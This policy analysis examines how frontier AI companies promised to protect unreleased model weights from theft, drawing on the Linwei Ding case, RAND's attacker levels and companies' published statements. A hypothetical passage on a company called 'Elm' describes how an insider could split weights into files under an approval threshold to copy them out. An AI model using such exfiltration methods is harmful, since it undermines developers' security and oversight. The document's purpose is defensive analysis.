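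Ding also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in the weeks after his interview. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing the statement.

The access rule did not stop Ding, because his job gave him permission to see the files. Google seems to have interpreted "job" broadly, since his work included software for GPUs, yet he took detailed specifications of TPUs. Narrower permissions might have reduced what he could take. The logs recorded the uploads, but nobody acted on that record until Google had another reason to suspect him.

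The location check also had a weakness. Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. If Ding also logged in from a Chinese address on those days, the mismatch should have triggered the signal, but the indictment does not mention that it did. The colleague may have thought the scans were a harmless favour, and a rule about access to files does not prevent that kind of help.

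Ding's method of pasting text into a notes application would have been almost useless for stealing weights. The jury heard that he took more than 2,000 pages, which amounts to a few megabytes of text. A one-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times larger. The case therefore understates how well the same company could guard its weights. The failures unrelated to file size are more worrying. A company that left its logs unexamined for months, or took a suspect's word that he had deleted everything, could lose weights in the same way if the thief found a way to get them out.

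The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), dated 5 March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft and referred to more than 500 files. The department unsealed it on the day of his arrest. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

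On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

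The acquittal makes it harder to say what kind of insider Ding was. He looks more like an ambitious founder than a state agent, and his uploads began about three weeks before the first job-offer emails that prosecutors cited. If prosecutors with search warrants and his private messages could not prove whom he meant to benefit, a company's security team is unlikely to work it out while the person still works there. Commitment 3 therefore sensibly applies the same measures to every insider, whatever their motive. But those measures also have to work. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google took 19 months to discover it.

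## Which attackers the wording implied

Insiders are the only attackers that either text names. "Cybersecurity" implies that someone might break in from outside, but that could be a teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and stopping the intelligence service costs far more. The preamble to the July 2023 text refers to "cyber and insider threats", which describes two ways of reaching the weights but not who might use them.

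A reader could plausibly infer which attackers were meant from the comparison with trade secrets, from the preamble's mention of national security, or from the risk thresholds in the Seoul text.

### The trade-secret reading

This reading relies on the commercial language of Commitment 3:

1. Companies promised to treat weights as core intellectual property, with an insider programme consistent with the protection of their trade secrets.
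2. A company protects its trade secrets against people who could profit from them, mainly competitors, criminals and dishonest staff.
3. The safeguards therefore have to be good enough against competitors, criminals and dishonest staff, but they don't have to stop a state.

The wording matches how people usually talk about corporate security. RAND observed in 2024 that discussions of security at commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by states.

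The second premise is weak because governments steal trade secrets too, which is why economic espionage is a crime in the United States. RAND's examples of real attacks include Operation Aurora, in which hackers used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies. Four days after the White House announcement, WilmerHale explained Commitment 3 in purely commercial terms, as protection for valuable information, but still listed "rival companies or nation-states" as the likely thieves.

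A narrower version of the reading still holds despite this objection. The standard is relative, so Microsoft has to defend its weights against foreign intelligence services if it defends its source code against them, while a start-up that has never defended anything against a state doesn't have to start. The same sentence would then imply different attackers for different signatories, which is awkward in a joint promise.

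### The national-security reading

Someone who thinks the companies promised to keep out states could argue as follows:

1. The July preamble says that companies have a duty to "put security first", and it mentions protecting national security as part of that duty.
2. Commitment 3 comes under the heading "Security", so it is one of the ways in which companies carry out the duty.
3. A hostile state that obtained the weights of a powerful model would endanger national security.
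4. The safeguards therefore have to be good enough against states.

The first premise depends on an ambiguous sentence, which requires companies to safeguard their models and to share best practices and standards "to prevent misuse, reduce risks to society, and protect national security". Those aims most naturally apply to the sharing, which comes immediately before them, but they could apply to both activities, since safeguarding a model may protect national security too. Still, the end of a sentence in an introduction is weak support for the premise, and Commitment 3 itself doesn't mention national security.

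The July text discusses national security in detail only in connection with misuse. Under Commitment 1, companies test whether a model could help someone develop a weapon or find software vulnerabilities. A terrorist group with stolen weights could pose that danger, so even if Commitment 3 exists to protect national security, the attacker it guards against doesn't have to be a state.

Reading Commitment 3 as requiring companies to defeat a determined and capable state also has a practical problem, because every signatory would have broken it on the first day. The companies were making their commitments "immediately", but ten months later RAND still thought it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against such a state using off-the-shelf products and standard practices.

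The reading is more plausible in a weaker form. The storage rule only requires an environment that will "reduce the risk" of unsanctioned release, so a company might have to make a serious effort to defend against states without having to guarantee success. A company that chose not to defend against foreign intelligence services would still fall short of this weaker requirement.

### The risk-based reading

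The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, supports a different argument:

1. Companies set thresholds beyond which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable (paragraph II).
2. They use measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" to keep risks within those thresholds (paragraph III).
3. The risk from theft depends on what the model can do and what the thief would do with it.
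4. The controls therefore have to stop any attacker whose success would push the risk over a threshold.

On this reading, the list of attackers a company must defend against grows as its models become more dangerous. The theft of a model that can do little more than draft emails would be a commercial loss but hardly a severe risk. If the company's next model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it would have to keep that model away from terrorists and from anyone who might publish it.

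Which attacker matters most depends on the model, and it isn't always the most capable one. A state with its own weapons laboratories might learn little from the pathogen model, whereas a resentful engineer who posted it online would make it available to everyone. For a model that excels at finding software vulnerabilities, a state might be the worst thief, because it has the staff and the motive to use it on a large scale.

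The reading's main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and estimates its own risks, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company can therefore reduce the range of attackers it is expected to guard against by judging its model harmless. In June 2024, the month after Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. The remark appears in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. She may well have been right, since studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. If she was, paragraph III required little security from Anthropic at the time.

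However, Paragraph V commits companies to keep checking whether their measures are adequate, so an estimate about a 2024 model can't justify weak security for a much more capable one.

This is the best reading of paragraph III, because the thresholds are part of what the companies promised. Several companies later named attackers in their safety frameworks. But the reading has no obvious basis in the White House text, and Adobe, Apple and the four other companies that signed only that text never promised to set thresholds.

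### RAND's five levels of attacker

Words such as "criminal" and "state" are too vague to show whether a company's controls are good enough. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) offers a more precise scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. RAND developed the scale with the help of 32 interviews with experts, including national security officials and senior security staff from frontier AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full definitions.

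| Level | Typical attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and hacker groups making a low-priority attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
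| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, and help from a state |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND ranks operations rather than the groups that run them, so the same attacker can appear at different levels. A criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one company. According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

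RAND put a lone engineer and a crime syndicate at the same level, OC3, because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, so a company could spend enough for OC3 and still be badly exposed to one of them if it put all the money into stopping the other.

For each level of attacker, RAND also describes a security level, SL1 to SL5, with a list of measures that would probably stop that attacker. (At SL5 the claim is weaker: RAND says only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most such operations, and that nobody could yet reach this level.) These lists make it possible to place the three measures in Commitment 3 on the scale:

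- Giving people only the access they need appears at SL1.
- Keeping weights on servers instead of personal devices, one part of a secure environment, appears at SL2.
- An insider threat programme first appears at SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 altogether, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The measures RAND added to counter state attackers start at SL4. They include isolated storage for the weights and hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave. Commitment 3 mentions neither, although a company could adopt both as part of an "appropriately secure environment".

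The paragraph has no measure designed to stop states, which is some evidence that the drafters were not writing mainly about them. It isn't conclusive, because proper treatment of the weights only "includes" the access rule and the insider programme, and that leaves room for other measures. The insider programme does set a minimum, because a company can't keep that part of the promise with SL2 security, however well it defends itself against outsiders.

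### One company under the three readings

Suppose that a company called Elm signed both sets of commitments and has an unreleased model in scope. The model's weights take up two terabytes. Elm protects them as follows:

- It keeps them encrypted on central servers in a guarded data centre, with no copies on laptops.
- It allows 60 engineers to copy them. Each engineer logs in with a physical security key, and the servers record every access.
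- It requires a colleague's approval for any transfer of more than 50 gigabytes.
- It uses software that flags unusual downloads, and an analyst reviews the alerts every weekday morning.
- It hires specialists once a year to try to break in.

Elm protects its other major secret, its training code, in the same way. Its controls include many of RAND's SL2 measures and a few from SL3.

A disgruntled engineer among the 60 can get around the approval rule by splitting the weights into 41 files of just under 50 gigabytes each, so that none of them needs a colleague's approval. Copying them all over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours. If he starts on Friday night, he has a complete copy before the analyst sees the alerts on Monday.

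A ransomware group locks a victim's files, or threatens to publish stolen ones, until the victim pays. Elm's security keys will probably keep out a group that attacks it as one of thousands of targets, but they are less certain to stop one that spends months on Elm alone. Elm might not find a weakness until the next annual test, whereas RAND's SL3 calls for continual testing and two independent layers of security. A group that took over an engineer's account could also split the weights into 41 files.

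A state service running an OC4 operation has 100 people and a year. It could use software vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, bribe one of Elm's 60 engineers, or get someone hired there. RAND recommends four independent layers of security against such an attacker, and Elm has nothing close to that. Elm would probably lose the weights and might not find out for years.

| Are Elm's controls good enough against... | Trade-secret reading | National-security reading | Risk-based reading |
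|---|---|---|---|
| A disgruntled engineer? | No, because the insider programme isn't "robust" | No | Only if a public leak would stay within Elm's thresholds |
| A ransomware group? | Yes, because the training code has the same protection | Doubtful | Doubtful if the model is dangerous, otherwise yes |
| A state service? | Yes, because Elm doesn't defend its code against states either | No | Only if the state's use of the model would stay within Elm's thresholds |

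In the trade-secret column, only the word "robust" counts against Elm, although both the engineer and the state service could probably take the weights. In the risk-based column, the same controls could be adequate for a model that drafts emails and badly inadequate for one that helps people make pathogens.

The engineer is the least controversial case, because both texts mention insiders. Paragraph III might not require Elm to stop him from taking a harmless model, but Elm also promised in Seoul to invest in insider safeguards. The flaw is also easy to fix. If Elm limited each engineer to 50 gigabytes a day without approval, he would need 40 days to take the model, and the analyst would have that long to notice.

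The readings differ most over the state service, which is also the most expensive attacker to defend against. Moving to SL4 would mean isolating the weights, redesigning parts of the data centre and making researchers' work harder. RAND's experts disagreed about whether this would help. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Neither text makes clear whether companies had promised to spend the money.

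### What other texts said about attackers

Governments issued three documents on similar subjects within four days in October 2023. They came too late to influence the White House commitments in July, but seven months before the Seoul ones.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice for AI companies, was the most explicit about attackers. It advises companies to identify the threats they face, which "may include terrorism or hostile state threats" as well as more local ones. It also warns that recruiting insiders is attractive to attackers. It therefore treats insiders and outside attackers as parts of the same problem, and recommends screening everyone with access, including temporary and contract workers, according to the risks of their role.

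The line about terrorism and hostile states is general protective security advice, not specific to weights, and the word "may" leaves the choice of threats to the company. Even so, British officials had a short phrase for the attackers that Commitment 3 doesn't name. The same government helped broker the Seoul commitments, but their text includes neither that phrase nor anything like it.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, since revoked, contains the phrase "sophisticated threats". It would be easy to take this as the standard for protecting weights, but the text in the Federal Register (2023) uses it for something else. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their security, and it dealt with training and weights separately:

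- On training, companies had to report how they protected "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". Integrity means freedom from tampering, so this was mainly about sabotage.
- On weights, they had to report who possessed them and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect" them. The order didn't mention an attacker here.

Both were duties to report. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

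The order was more specific about attackers in its provisions on cloud computing, which come a few paragraphs later and refer to "foreign malicious cyber actors" who might rent American computers. So three months after Commitment 3, the same administration was willing to name foreign attackers in a public document, but it still didn't do so in the clause on weights.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* combines the trade-secret and risk-based readings. It mentions terrorism and "non-state actors" only when discussing misuse of AI systems, and it names only insiders as a threat to the weights. Its drafters reworked the American wording in several places and could easily have added an outside attacker, but did not.

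These comparisons show that naming states would have taken only a few words, but not why the drafters left those words out. Companies may have refused to promise something they couldn't deliver. The drafters may also have assumed that "cybersecurity" obviously covered every kind of hacker, in which case the omission isn't evidence that they meant to exclude states.

The Seoul signatories came from several countries and would not have agreed on which states were hostile. For the Chinese developer Zhipu, the foreign intelligence service to worry about might be American. RAND also warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A promise to keep out "state actors" would have raised the question of whether the term included the company's own government.

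That explanation works less well for the July text, which only American companies signed. The administration hoped the text would support international agreements, and the fact sheet in AGORA lists 20 countries it had consulted, but China wasn't one of them.

### What officials said about China

American officials were openly worried about state attackers when the companies signed. According to Ee and O'Brien, Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal models from leading AI companies. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed leading AI labs on cybersecurity. Ee and O'Brien saw those briefings as an attempt to prevent such thefts.

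At least one company had the same worry. On the day of the announcement, The Washington Times (2023) reported that Google had privately told lawmakers in May that its work was becoming vulnerable to China. A source close to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said this fear had led Google DeepMind, the company's AI research team, to rethink what it published. The newspaper linked Google's concern to the promise about weights, although a policy on publishing research protects ideas more than weights.

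None of these remarks is about the wording of Commitment 3, and they can support opposite conclusions. If both sides had been discussing Chinese espionage for months, they may have seen no need to mention it, and a company could hardly claim later that it had never considered the threat. But they may also have deliberately excluded it from the written promise.

The first conclusion is probably closer to the truth about effort. It would be strange for a company to attend a government briefing on state hackers, promise that government to invest in cybersecurity, and then ignore state hackers. But a warning about China doesn't specify whether a company has to withstand an OC4 operation or merely make one more expensive. The officials' statements therefore support only the weaker form of the national-security reading.

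### The OpenAI intrusion

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from a New York Times report carried by The Star. The report relied on two people familiar with the incident.

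The executives didn't tell the public about the break-in because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They didn't consider the break-in a threat to national security, because they thought that the person responsible was a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager who worked on the safety of future models, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said that OpenAI had cited a leak of other information but that its real motive was political. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

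The executives may have been right about the hacker, but "no known ties" means only that OpenAI hadn't found any. Because they had decided that the hacker was a private individual, they didn't consult the FBI, which had better means of checking.

Their reasoning would have been more dangerous if the hacker had taken weights. A private individual can sell a copy to a government or post it online, so knowing who the first thief is does little to predict who will end up with the model. Under the risk-based reading, a company would have to consider everyone who might obtain the weights from the hacker, whereas the trade-secret reading would make the theft mainly the company's own loss, and the company could more easily justify keeping quiet.

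OpenAI didn't violate Commitment 3, because the break-in happened before the White House commitments and Commitment 3 covers weights, not design details. The White House held a meeting on cybersecurity threats, requested by OpenAI and three other companies, after OpenAI told its staff about the break-in and before the July commitments. OpenAI may have mentioned the break-in there, since the New York Times reported only that the company hadn't told law enforcement.

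By July 2024 Nakasone, who had been warning about threats from states, had left the government and joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI couldn't exclude people from the countries it was worried about, because federal and Californian law prevented it from rejecting staff for their nationality. Matt Knight, its head of security, said that the company needed the best minds and that this came "with some risks".

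The UK government recommended a simpler rule in its October 2023 guide. Companies should report any security compromise or near miss to the authorities, so they don't have to work out who was responsible before deciding whether to report it. Neither set of commitments contains this rule, and the information-sharing promises in Commitment 2 and Seoul's paragraph VII are looser. A signatory that suffered the same kind of break-in after 2023 could keep it from the FBI for the same reason without clearly breaking either promise.

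## How companies interpreted the White House commitment

Since the text doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards had to stop, the best remaining evidence is what the companies said about it. The first seven signatories had several occasions to explain themselves:

- In July 2023, Microsoft and Anthropic published their own lists of security measures within days of the announcement.
- In October 2023, all seven published safety policies at the request of the UK government, which was about to host the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. One of the nine areas it asked about was security controls for model weights. The UK government wanted the policies to show how companies were putting their voluntary commitments into practice.
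- In May and June 2024, OpenAI published two long posts on protecting its models.
- In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. The Brennan Center (2025) published the replies.

Some companies described controls for the model weights, some cited company-wide security, and some wrote about a different subject. Several did more than one of these.

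### Controls for the weights themselves

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) appeared four days after the White House announcement. The post doesn't mention the commitments, but it addresses the same topic as Commitment 3 and is stricter.

Its main recommendation is "two-party control", under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must give a coworker a business reason, and the access is granted for a limited time. Anthropic wanted companies to apply this to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought that even young companies without a large firm's resources could manage it.

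Commitment 3 limits access to people whose jobs require it, whereas under two-party control even those people have no access most of the time. Suppose 60 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week. If their access is permanent, a hacker who takes over any of the 60 accounts can reach the weights immediately. If access expires after each use, only one or two accounts have it at any moment on average, so the hacker would usually have to trick a second employee into approving a request.

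Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software, SSDF and SLSA. Used together, they create a chain of custody that lets someone trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. The standards help more against tampering than theft, although more secure software also gives hackers fewer ways in.

The post sets a higher standard than Commitment 3. Anthropic wrote that companies must secure frontier models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", while the standard in Commitment 3 is the care a company already takes of its best trade secrets. Anthropic also wanted governments to work with AI labs as they do with critical infrastructure sectors such as financial services, partly so that labs and agencies would share more information about threats. It suggested making the security measures a condition of government contracts,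 and perhaps a legal requirement later.

Much of the post was therefore advice to governments and other labs. Anthropic described itself as still "in the process of implementing" the measures. It had a chance to report its progress in October, in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), but the relevant answer, *Security controls including securing model weights*, has only three short paragraphs. The last refers readers to a blog post for the company's "views and practices". This is almost certainly the July post, because the answer reuses that post's opening sentence.

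OpenAI took longer to give details. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full, and its vice president Anna Makanju said that they contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate on AI laws. The company added nothing about how it would carry out Commitment 3. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) came almost a year later and was much more informative. It echoes the commitment by calling unreleased weights "core intellectual property" that the company must protect from "unauthorized release". The main controls work as follows:

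- An employee who wants access to stored weights asks for it through an internal tool called AccessManager. More than one person has to approve the request, and the access expires unless someone renews it.
- The storage connects to the research systems through private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet.
- Computers in the research environment can send data only to internet addresses on an approved list.
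- Other systems look for intruders and misuse, but OpenAI deliberately withholds the details.
- OpenAI's own specialists and an outside consultancy have tested the defences by simulating attacks.

OpenAI's statement directly addresses Commitment 3, including the access and storage rules, and describes most of the controls in the present tense. The insider-threat programme is harder to judge because its details are secret, though a company has good reason not to tell its staff how it monitors them.

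The controls also have limits. A list of approved addresses would stop an engineer from sending weights to a server at home. It might not stop an upload to the engineer's personal account with an approved storage service, unless OpenAI blocks that separately. OpenAI also allows exceptions when research requires them, with other controls to compensate.

The post covers only the research environment, not the servers that run ChatGPT for customers. If the weights of a commercially available model still count as unreleased, it leaves out the systems that hold OpenAI's most widely used models.

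OpenAI went beyond Commitment 3 by listing "algorithmic secrets" among what the research environment protects. But controls on research servers would not have prevented the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum.

Microsoft made a narrower promise about model weights. *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023), dated two days before the White House announcement, lists 14 of the company's own commitments. Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", with stricter controls for highly capable models. It also promised to monitor its AI systems for data theft by "either insider or external actors" and to continue investigating insider threats under its internal policies.

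In October, Microsoft (2023) repeated the sentence about encryption in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* almost word for word, but in the present tense, so it now described a practice rather than an intention. Microsoft did not say when the encryption began, and it may have been encrypting weights before July. The changes it reported making since July were closer links between its internal standards for responsible AI and secure software.

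Encryption protects weights if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. But OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that a company has to decrypt weights to use them, so an intruder on the computers running the model may still be able to take them. Encryption also doesn't stop an engineer with permission to decrypt the weights from taking them. For those cases, Microsoft relied on company-wide access controls and monitoring, which fit Commitment 3 reasonably well but are not specific to weights.

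In its January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center, Inflection said that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit, and that it let only authorised staff handle them, after additional background checks. It said it also paid outside researchers to look for ways to extract its data, including weights.

Inflection responded to the White House fact sheet's summary of Commitment 3, which it quoted, rather than to the full text. The summary mentions "insider threat safeguards" but not the detection programme that the full text calls for, and Inflection didn't describe one. Background checks reduce the chance of hiring a thief, but they can't detect an employee who accepts a bribe after being hired.

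### General corporate security

Google mostly responded by describing its company-wide security. In its October 2023 policy, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models on Google's infrastructure. Google's security staff monitor all of the company's products and systems around the clock, and one team focuses on insider threats. Other teams attack the company's systems to find weaknesses.

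Google DeepMind's answer has some merit because Commitment 3 sets a relative standard, so a company with strong defences can comply by using them to protect its weights. But the company did not say how many people could copy the weights, or whether the weights received the same protection as Google's most valuable trade secrets.

Having an insider-threat team also does not prove that a company will catch insiders. When Google DeepMind published the policy, Google had not yet discovered Linwei Ding's first uploads.

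Google DeepMind did mention one project specific to weights, which was to strengthen its defences against the theft of weights "that pose significant misuse risks". The work was still in progress and covered fewer models than Commitment 3, which protects any sufficiently powerful model, dangerous or not. The company reasoned that strong security was essential for dangerous models because a stolen model could spread irreversibly. It thought the models of the time were unlikely to need the new methods it was preparing. This reasoning is closer to the risk-based approach that companies agreed to in Seoul the following year than to Commitment 3's trade-secret standard.

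Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* (2023) reported the company's progress on the eight commitments. It answers Commitments 3 and 4 together, although the first is about protecting weights and the second is about rewarding people who report flaws. Google listed its Secure AI Framework, a general guide to securing AI systems, and said it was developing internal standards and controls for the "provenance, confidentiality, and integrity" of its models. Confidentiality is the part that concerns theft. Google didn't describe the controls, and it mentioned insiders only when restating the title of Commitment 3.

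Google's reply to the Brennan Center in January 2025 was no more specific. Google reused the 2023 description of its infrastructure and cited the Secure AI Framework again, but left out the insider team and the work on preventing the theft of weights. Both may have continued, and Google may have chosen to highlight other work. It did mention its new policy on severe risks, but under Commitment 7, which is about research.

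Amazon's reply also covered general security, but mostly that of its customers. It said its cloud service encrypts customers' data in storage and in transit, and lets customers use their own encryption keys. Customers can also connect to customised versions of its Nova models without sending traffic over the public internet. Amazon added that its AI services had earned certification under an international standard on managing AI.

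These measures would reassure a bank worried about sending its records to an AI model. Commitment 3 deals with a different risk, that someone will steal the model from Amazon. Amazon may well protect its own weights with the same tools, but it did not mention weights or insiders in its reply, even though the Brennan Center had asked companies to address the numbered commitments. Amazon said that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments", but its examples were testing, work with other companies, and labels for AI-generated content.

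Palantir, which joined in September 2023, gave the same kind of answer for a better reason. It told the Brennan Center that it had "limited exposure" to the problem because developing foundation models (large models that others can adapt for many purposes) was not a core part of its business, so it had less need to protect weights. It then referred to its general security. Palantir evidently thought that Commitment 3 was about a company's own models, which is the most natural reading of the text.

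### Answers about a different subject

People use "AI security" to mean keeping a model from being stolen, stopping users from manipulating it, or using AI to defend other computer systems. Commitment 3 is about theft and leaks, but companies asked about it often wrote about the other two meanings.

In its October 2023 policy, OpenAI said it was "continuing to invest" in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for weights, repeating the title of Commitment 3. It also described a $1 million grant programme for using AI in cybersecurity and a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws in its products. Google's progress report similarly included a government competition with $20 million in rewards for using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities. In 2025 Google also cited its AI Cyber Defense Initiative and the Coalition for Secure AI, a group that develops shared security tools and advice.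 Eight of the coalition's 13 founding members had signed the White House commitments.

These projects may be valuable, but most belong under other parts of the White House text. Commitment 8 lists "combating cyber threats" among the problems companies should use AI to solve. Commitment 4 covers rewards for reporting flaws, although these can also protect weights if they encourage researchers to look for ways to steal the weights, as Inflection's scheme did. The coalition might help indirectly if Google and other members use its tools to protect their own models.

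The testing section of Microsoft's October policy discussed prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to make a model misbehave. A different section, on model weights, covered access, monitoring and encryption. Microsoft's January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center addressed only a separate agreement on AI and elections, which the Brennan Center had also asked about.

Meta's public position centred on openness. The spokesperson who answered Kahn did not explain how Meta would protect weights before releasing them. The UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023) lists a section on weight security in Meta's October policy, as it does for the other six companies. But Wang and colleagues, who searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, did not find enough to show that Meta had secured its weights, limited access to them, or set up an insider-threat programme. They reached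 the same conclusion about Inflection, which had not yet replied to the Brennan Center.

That judgment is based on what Meta disclosed, and its actual security may have been much better. Meta had less commercial reason than OpenAI to keep its weights secret permanently, but the LLaMA leak had shown that it still needed a plan to protect them before release.

### Attackers, and whether the controls existed

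The statements also differ in which attackers they mention and whether the company was describing something it already did.

| Statement | Attackers mentioned | Practice or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Insiders, and "highly resourced malicious cyber actors" | Measures it was still putting in place |
| Microsoft, July 2023 | "Insider or external actors" | Promises, some of them to continue existing practice |
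| Microsoft, October 2023 | "External and internal threats" | Practice |
| Google DeepMind, October 2023 | Insiders, and people who will try to steal models | Practice for general security, work in progress for weights |
| Google, autumn 2023 | None | A mixture |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | "Sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims", and cloud staff working for an adversary | Mostly intention |
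| OpenAI, June 2024 | No specific group, but the controls cover staff and hijacked accounts | Practice |
| Amazon, January 2025 | None | Practice, mainly for customers' data |
| Google, January 2025 | None | Practice |
| Inflection, January 2025 | None | Practice |

No company explicitly named a foreign government as an attacker in these statements, but Anthropic and OpenAI came close. "Highly resourced" and "strategic aims" fit an intelligence service much better than a ransomware group. Anthropic also introduced its recommendations by warning that advanced AI could upend "national security affairs within and among nation-states". At least two signatories therefore seem to have considered states a threat to their weights. This gives some support to the weaker form of the national-security reading, in which companies had to make a serious effort to stop states but did not have to guarantee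 success.

Neither company claimed to have the necessary defences. In its May 2024 post, which cites its security commitments to the White House, OpenAI proposed six measures for the future. One was to use chips that keep weights encrypted until a model needs them, so that only authorised chips could decrypt a stolen copy. OpenAI warned that the technology was new and its success "far from given". It also wanted to isolate sensitive systems from the internet, and to protect weights even if an adversary bribed cloud engineers or stole their passwords. For data centres, it suggested a remote switch to wipe data after a break-in and a ban on bringing in storage devices.

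The June post describes controls that OpenAI already had, but it no longer mentions attackers with strategic aims. Its "Threat Model" section explains what the company wants to protect but not from whom. OpenAI had said in May it defended against sophisticated attackers "every day", which shows that it took them seriously but not that its controls could stop them.

The other statements have the same gap. Companies that described controls already in place mentioned only broad groups of attackers, such as insiders and outsiders, or no attackers at all. They had good reason to be vague, because a company that named the attackers it could stop would tell stronger ones that they might succeed. Any company that claimed in 2024 to be safe from a determined foreign intelligence service would also have contradicted RAND.

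## How the Seoul pledge was carried out in safety frameworks

The White House commitments left each company to decide whether and when to explain how it protected its weights. In Seoul, according to the text in AGORA, the companies agreed to develop frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" before the next summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit began.

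### What a framework had to contain

In its framework, a company sets out its risk thresholds and the measures, such as controls on unreleased weights, that will keep risk within them. Under paragraph II, the company must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

A company can satisfy paragraph II without naming anyone who might steal the weights. The examples it must give come closest to requiring a named attacker. An example about a terrorist group running a stolen model would name one, but an example about a customer misusing a chatbot would also satisfy the paragraph, without mentioning theft.

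The promise to invest in safeguards for model weights is in the separate "current best practices" sentence, which sets no deadline and doesn't require a document. A company could keep this promise without publishing anything, and publishing a framework doesn't prove that it did. The transparency duty in paragraph VII doesn't cover the promise either, because it applies only to paragraphs I to VI.

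The text also allows companies to change their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its framework without necessarily breaking the pledge.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed these twelve in December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund updated for the research organisation GovAI in March 2026, gives the most recent count, also twelve.

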